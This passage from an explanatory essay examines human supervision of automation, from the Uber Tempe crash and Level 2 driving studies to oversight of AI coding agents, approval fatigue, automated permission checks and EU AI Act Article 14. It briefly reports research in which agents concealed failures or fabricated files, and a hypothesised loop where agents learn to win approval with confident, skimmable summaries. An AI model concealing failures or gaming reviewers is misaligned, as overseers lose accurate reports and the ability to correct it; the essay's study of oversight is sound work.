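| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for a second | Looking down |
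| 1 | | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator is steering | Turns the wheel |

The system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

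Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After it, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If the car had immediately braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

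The car therefore left the emergency to the operator without alerting her, which is the opposite of an interlocked transition. Even a clearer transfer at the start of the pause would probably have come too late. An alert then would have given her only 1.2 seconds, and drivers in the test-track study of urgent alerts took about 2 seconds to respond.

Paying attention would have helped much more. A driver at 44 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same limit stops in about 58 metres, so noticing Herzberg 3 seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop. In a test four nights later, a police officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

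The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident.

### What Uber did to keep operators alert

Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had simplified the recording and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The real figure might be lower, because people are less likely to watch television next to a colleague, or higher, if each relied on the other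 to watch the road.

A camera recorded the operators, but Uber's managers seldom checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

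The company had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off while the company's system was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow if both sent them. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

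This part of the accident supports the case for clear authority. The engineers avoided a conflict between two machines by removing one of them, and lost the protection it offered. After the crash, Uber and Volvo changed the radar frequencies and set priorities between the two systems so that both could run together. A priority rule works immediately between machines because neither has to regain attention first, as a supervisor looking at a phone would.

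### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A camera that reacted to every glance at a phone might have prevented the Tempe crash, but supervisors can also crash while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments in which people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

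*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Before the drive, the researchers had told them to supervise continuously and had given objects in the lane as an example of something they would have to handle themselves. Drivers who looked away too much received reminders, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

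| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Did not have to | 12 of 46 |
| Reported high trust that the car would handle the object | 21 of 46 |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 of 30 |

Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. About half never began to steer. They formally had control authority and a duty to intervene, but they behaved as if the car had control, which produced a control deficit. The car's half hour of faultless driving seems to have shaped their expectations more than the instructions did.

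The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had crashed. Some may also have seen no need to swerve for a rubbish bag, although about the same share hit the inflatable car. None of the 76 drove by hand, so the experiment cannot show how many would have crashed without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that drivers responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when supervising a hands-off Level 2 system than when driving themselves.

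### Partial automation on public roads

It is unclear whether these late responses make Level 2 cars more dangerous overall, because the automation may also prevent some crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but this does not show that the automation makes driving more dangerous.

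Crash rates are also hard to compare if drivers use automation mostly on safer roads. Suppose cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2 times on other roads, and that automation makes no difference. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles, the automated rate will be 0.65 and the manual rate 1.55, so automation will seem to prevent more than half of all crashes.

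American crash counts are also incomplete, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve partial automation, but they learn of these crashes in different ways and sometimes late. Ford's cars, for instance, did not automatically send the company an alert when an airbag went off.

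The same investigation covered two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people. Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered beforehand. Just before each crash, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the obstacle, much as in the test-track experiments.

The owner's manual clearly stated that drivers were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. But it left out that above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control would not slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, so drivers had no easy way to know how much depended on their attention. Ford had chosen this limit because the system could mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car and brake for no reason.

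The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash mainly to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. It also cited overreliance on the automation in both crashes. Two crashes cannot show how common such failures are. The Philadelphia driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and a drunk, speeding driver might well have crashed without automation.

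### How well driver monitoring works

One reply to the objection is that a car can check whether its driver is ready. Ford tried to do this with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and head. The system warned the driver after 5 seconds of looking away from the road, but the NTSB found that a brief glance back reset the timer. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second could spend 90% of a journey looking elsewhere without a warning. The system also could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it, and Ford had not designed it to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

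Manufacturers can fix some of these faults. The NTSB asked Ford to count short distractions over a longer period and to recognise objects held in the driver's line of sight. The first change has some support from the test track. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the previous half hour. To judge such a warning, designers would also need to know how many it would flag among the drivers who did not crash.

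Monitoring works best for what a sensor can observe directly. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But neither measure shows whether a driver wrongly expects the car to brake, and that expectation seems to have caused many of the crashes.

The car also has to respond sensibly when the driver fails the check. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems said the car would "kick you out" if they ignored its prompts. This gives control to someone who has just appeared inattentive, and a minimum risk manoeuvre would be safer. Another user found it hard to show that his hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off, so the check itself could cause an unplanned transition.

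Designers could also reverse the roles, as in the F-16's ground-collision system, so that the person drives and the car takes over only when the camera detects distraction.

### Supervisors who are not in the car

Driverless vehicles still need people to handle some problems, but those people may be in a control room. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of work they do: helping passengers and arranging repairs, managing a fleet, and driving a vehicle from a distance.

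Remote driving is a harder version of the takeover problem. A driver who looks up from a book has at least felt the car's movements and heard the traffic. A remote operator may connect to a vehicle without having seen the previous minute of driving, and then gets only what the cameras and other sensors transmit. The connection also adds delay, and at 50 km/h a car travels 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second.

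Each operator will probably also have several vehicles, since assigning one operator to each vehicle would save little labour. Suppose each vehicle needs help once an hour, at random times, for an average of 2 minutes. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed call lengths, the average wait for help is 1 minute if the operator has 10 vehicles and 4 minutes if the operator has 20. A vehicle that needs help within seconds therefore cannot rely on the operator, even if the operator's authority over all 20 vehicles is perfectly clear.

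Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by asking less of the operator. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a Nissan scheme in which the operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it. A shuttle service in Texas had operators authorise a restart after the vehicle stopped for a person or an object. The operator then has time to look around, although a vehicle stopped in traffic may endanger others.

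These schemes work only if the vehicle detects that it needs help. The car in Tempe did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have requested help in time.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that arrangements like these shift blame onto the nearest human, whom she called a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

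Her argument explains why companies and regulators might keep a supervisor who cannot do the job. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, note that some decisions need a morally accountable party, which a machine cannot be. They add that supervisors who have lost awareness may be powerless when a system fails. An organisation that puts such a person in charge has someone to hold accountable but no effective safeguard.

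The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the operator had some control, because she could have put her phone away and would then probably have seen Herzberg. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator was at fault for watching television, and Uber was also at fault for a system in which it should have expected somebody to do so.

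Elish's description fits the test-track drivers better. If they had been on a public road, they would probably have been legally responsible, even though they were looking ahead and many had their hands on the wheel.

### Making liability follow control

Lawmakers can make whoever controls the car liable. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that China appears inclined to move liability to the carmaker while a Level 3 system is active. This would give carmakers a financial reason to make the system drive safely and stop them from blaming a passive user for its driving.

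Uber's operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off, so she would have been liable under a rule based only on who had control at the moment of the crash. Liability would instead have to depend on who had control when the danger arose, or stay with the manufacturer for some time after a takeover. That period should probably cover the 15 to 25 seconds that drivers may need to settle back into driving.

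A rule for Level 3 also does not help Level 2 drivers, who remain responsible throughout. It could encourage carmakers to sell a capable system as Level 2 so that liability stays with the customer.

### Which premises survive

Clear authority helps less when supervisors are unprepared, though its defenders can fairly reply that they never claimed it was sufficient. Suppose a takeover succeeds only if the supervisor is ready and understands that it is their turn to act, and that better design raises the chance that a ready supervisor understands this from 80% to 95%. Successful takeovers then rise from 72% to about 86% if supervisors are ready 90% of the time, but only from 24% to about 29% if they are ready 30% of the time.

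The fourth premise is that the design of transitions and of authority changes how takeovers go. The objection defeats the part about assigning authority to a person, because doing so did not get Uber's operator or the test-track drivers to act in time. The part about transitions still stands, because none of them received a timely signal. The case for clear priority between machines also stands.

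The third premise, that much of the harm comes from transfers or from confusion about control, is weaker than it looked. The test-track crashes fit it because the drivers expected the car to act. The Tempe crash fits it less well, because the operator was not watching and no transfer was under way until the last moment. Both cases support the first two premises, about overreliance and lost awareness. The conclusion therefore needs an added condition, already in the consistency rule, that whoever has authority must also be able to use it in time.

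## Supervising AI agents that carry out long tasks

Programmers also supervise automation when they ask an AI agent to add a feature to a website, leave it to work for half an hour and then review the result. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. Findings about pilots, plant operators and drivers apply only partly to this kind of supervision.

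### How the job differs

| | Plant, aircraft or car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation produces | A continuous process, such as a temperature or a path | Separate actions and finished pieces of work |
| Time to respond | Often seconds | Often minutes or hours, but some actions take effect at once |
| Number of systems | Usually one | Often several, sometimes thousands |
| What shows who may do what | A fixed set of modes | Permissions that can change during the work |

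A gap in control of a car is dangerous in itself because the car keeps moving when nobody is steering. The rules for stable switching matter much less when an AI agent writes code, since new code usually does nothing until someone runs it. But a coding error can be harder to notice than a temperature drift that an operator can see, because a wrong line may look just like a right one.

A person reviewing an agent's work can often take ten minutes to understand it rather than having to react within seconds, but the amount of work to review makes this difficult. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches, however, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from 25 minutes about three months earlier. A person who returns after 45 minutes hasn't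 seen what led to the current situation, and neither has a remote operator who has just connected to a vehicle.

A supervisor has more work to review with each added agent. If ten agents each deliver one piece of work an hour and a proper review takes 10 minutes, the supervisor has 100 minutes of reviewing to do every hour.

AI companies run far more agents than people could follow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies published voluntarily. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, so the company depended on the monitors for nearly everything else.

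In that paper, "handoff" means gradually delegating AI research to agents, including reviewing work and making decisions, until no human is involved. Unlike a car's takeover request, this handoff is not timed, and there may be no moment when one party gives up control and the other accepts it. Research on takeover times therefore has little bearing on it.

Users can also misunderstand permissions in ways that resemble mode errors. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In practice, such a rule lets the agent run almost any command. Some users may not realise this, just as the Asiana pilot misunderstood what the autothrottle would do.

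In "auto mode", an automated check approves or blocks each action, and the software ignores these broad rules until the user leaves that mode. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The machine starts this transition, but unlike a moving car, the agent can wait for an answer.

Tsamados and colleagues argued in 2024 that supervisory control fits language models poorly, because it assumes a fixed division of tasks, whereas people steer these models through regular conversation. They preferred to treat the person and the AI as a team. That view suits chatbots, but supervising an agent that works for 45 minutes between messages is closer to traditional supervisory control.

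### Thirty-six people checking a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks. In each task, they had the agent write one function, and they could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

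The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, an obvious defect made the checks fail. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks despite a silent defect. In one of these, a function that totaled customers' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

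Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate varied from 1 in 12 for the hardest defect to 9 in 12 for the refunds. The table shows what happened in the other 43 cases.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
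| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed failures largely because they were attending to other tasks. Here, people nearly always made some checks that the task didn't require, but many of those checks could not have revealed the defect, so counting checks alone would have made their oversight look better than it was.

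Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The amount of typing and cursor movement, eye movements, and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. People who fixed the defect did spend longer on the task (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, when they may have been reading and thinking. But the extra time could be a result of success as well as a cause, because a person who finds a defect then has to correct the code and test it again.

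The same problem affects participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked. Those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. They gave these ratings afterwards, when they knew they had found something.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying work.

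Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, they saw how their first solutions had done, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. People at work often don't learn what they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

An obvious failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

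The study shows that people often oversee agents badly without knowing it, but not that supervising made them worse at finding defects, because it had no comparison group that wrote the functions by hand. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic, whose own data cover far more people, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate for single actions doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

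The company's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Human review added almost nothing to the automated check. Testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so human review and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

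Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

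Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this test. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

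Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. In the company's earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. In about a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

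Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, without interrupting it. An agent that runs without approvals may also work for longer at a time, which gives users more chances to interrupt. The data don't show whether users interrupted when it mattered.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

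Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce more than people can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.
2. People who leave the thinking to AI lose skill and vigilance.
3. As a result, they approve more bad work.
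4. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents learn to win approval, for example with confident summaries that are easy to skim, and oversight gets worse still.

The first step has the best support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The experiments with 36 programmers and 1,053 testers are also consistent with this.

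For the second step, they rely mainly on older automation research, users' own reports and studies of people using other AI systems. One of these studies found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This finding does not show that they lost any ability lastingly, and the study did not test people overseeing agents. A direct test would follow two groups of programmers for a year, one overseeing agents and one writing code by hand, and regularly measure how many planted defects each group found.

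The fourth step is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". They cite evidence that users prefer chatbots that agree with them, but no experiment in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to oversee. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken this loop but also remove a human check.

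They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is under way. This reply is good for actions that cannot be undone, but weaker for code that is held for review. The finding that frequent users of agents were no better at catching silent defects is some reason to doubt that people will adapt through use alone.

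### Design advice, tested and borrowed

Four pieces of advice follow naturally from the research on transfers and authority. Most of the support for them is still by analogy.

| Advice | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| State what the agent may do without asking | Partial: Anthropic tested automatic enforcement of limits, but not whether people understood them |
| Pause at points where work can still be undone | Indirect: users reject plans far more often than single actions |
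| Hand back a usable account of the current state | Borrowed from research on situation awareness |
| Name one person who can stop the agent | Borrowed from aviation and other work on authority |

*Stating the limits* defines the agent's control authority. For example, it might be free to edit a separate copy of the code but have to ask before deleting data, spending money or sending anything outside the company. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that people usually specify the result they want much more clearly than the agent's authority. They suggest adapting older rules for when a system should act, ask or return control. These rules weigh the quality of the decision against delays and the burden of coordination. The paper does not test this proposal on today's agents.

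*Pausing before irreversible actions* would greatly reduce the number of approval requests. In Anthropic's earlier study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, although the company's own model classified them. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce 8 requests. But the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests may not be enough. Each request probably also has to show what would change and whether it could be undone.

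A usable account of the agent's work would list what it changed, left unfinished and did not test. In the billing task, a note that no test covered refunds would have pointed to the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend showing untested requirements, but have not tried it. The account also has to be true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or fabricated files, and suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

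Giving one named person the authority to stop the agent prevents a control deficit in which several colleagues each expect another to do it. If the work runs overnight, that person has to explicitly hand the authority to someone who is awake. Whoever holds it also needs the technical means to stop the agent and enough knowledge to recognise when to do so. Stopping halfway through a change to a database could damage it, so the agent needs a way to reach a safe state before it stops, much like an automated car's minimum risk manoeuvre.

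An organisation can check whether these measures work by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch, as both experiments did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already has a general requirement for human oversight, although it is not yet in force for the systems it covers. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, says that developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

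- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

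Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under it, but one that edits a company's website probably would not.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will first apply from 2 December 2027. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, that date is for stand-alone systems, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU cites delays in preparing technical standards as part of the background to the change.

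The clause on automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The paper also predicts that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. Awareness may not change behaviour much either. The programmers in the 2026 study knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, but still submitted code with most of the silent defects in it. A regulator would learn more about whether oversight works from the share of planted errors that overseers catch than from their training records.
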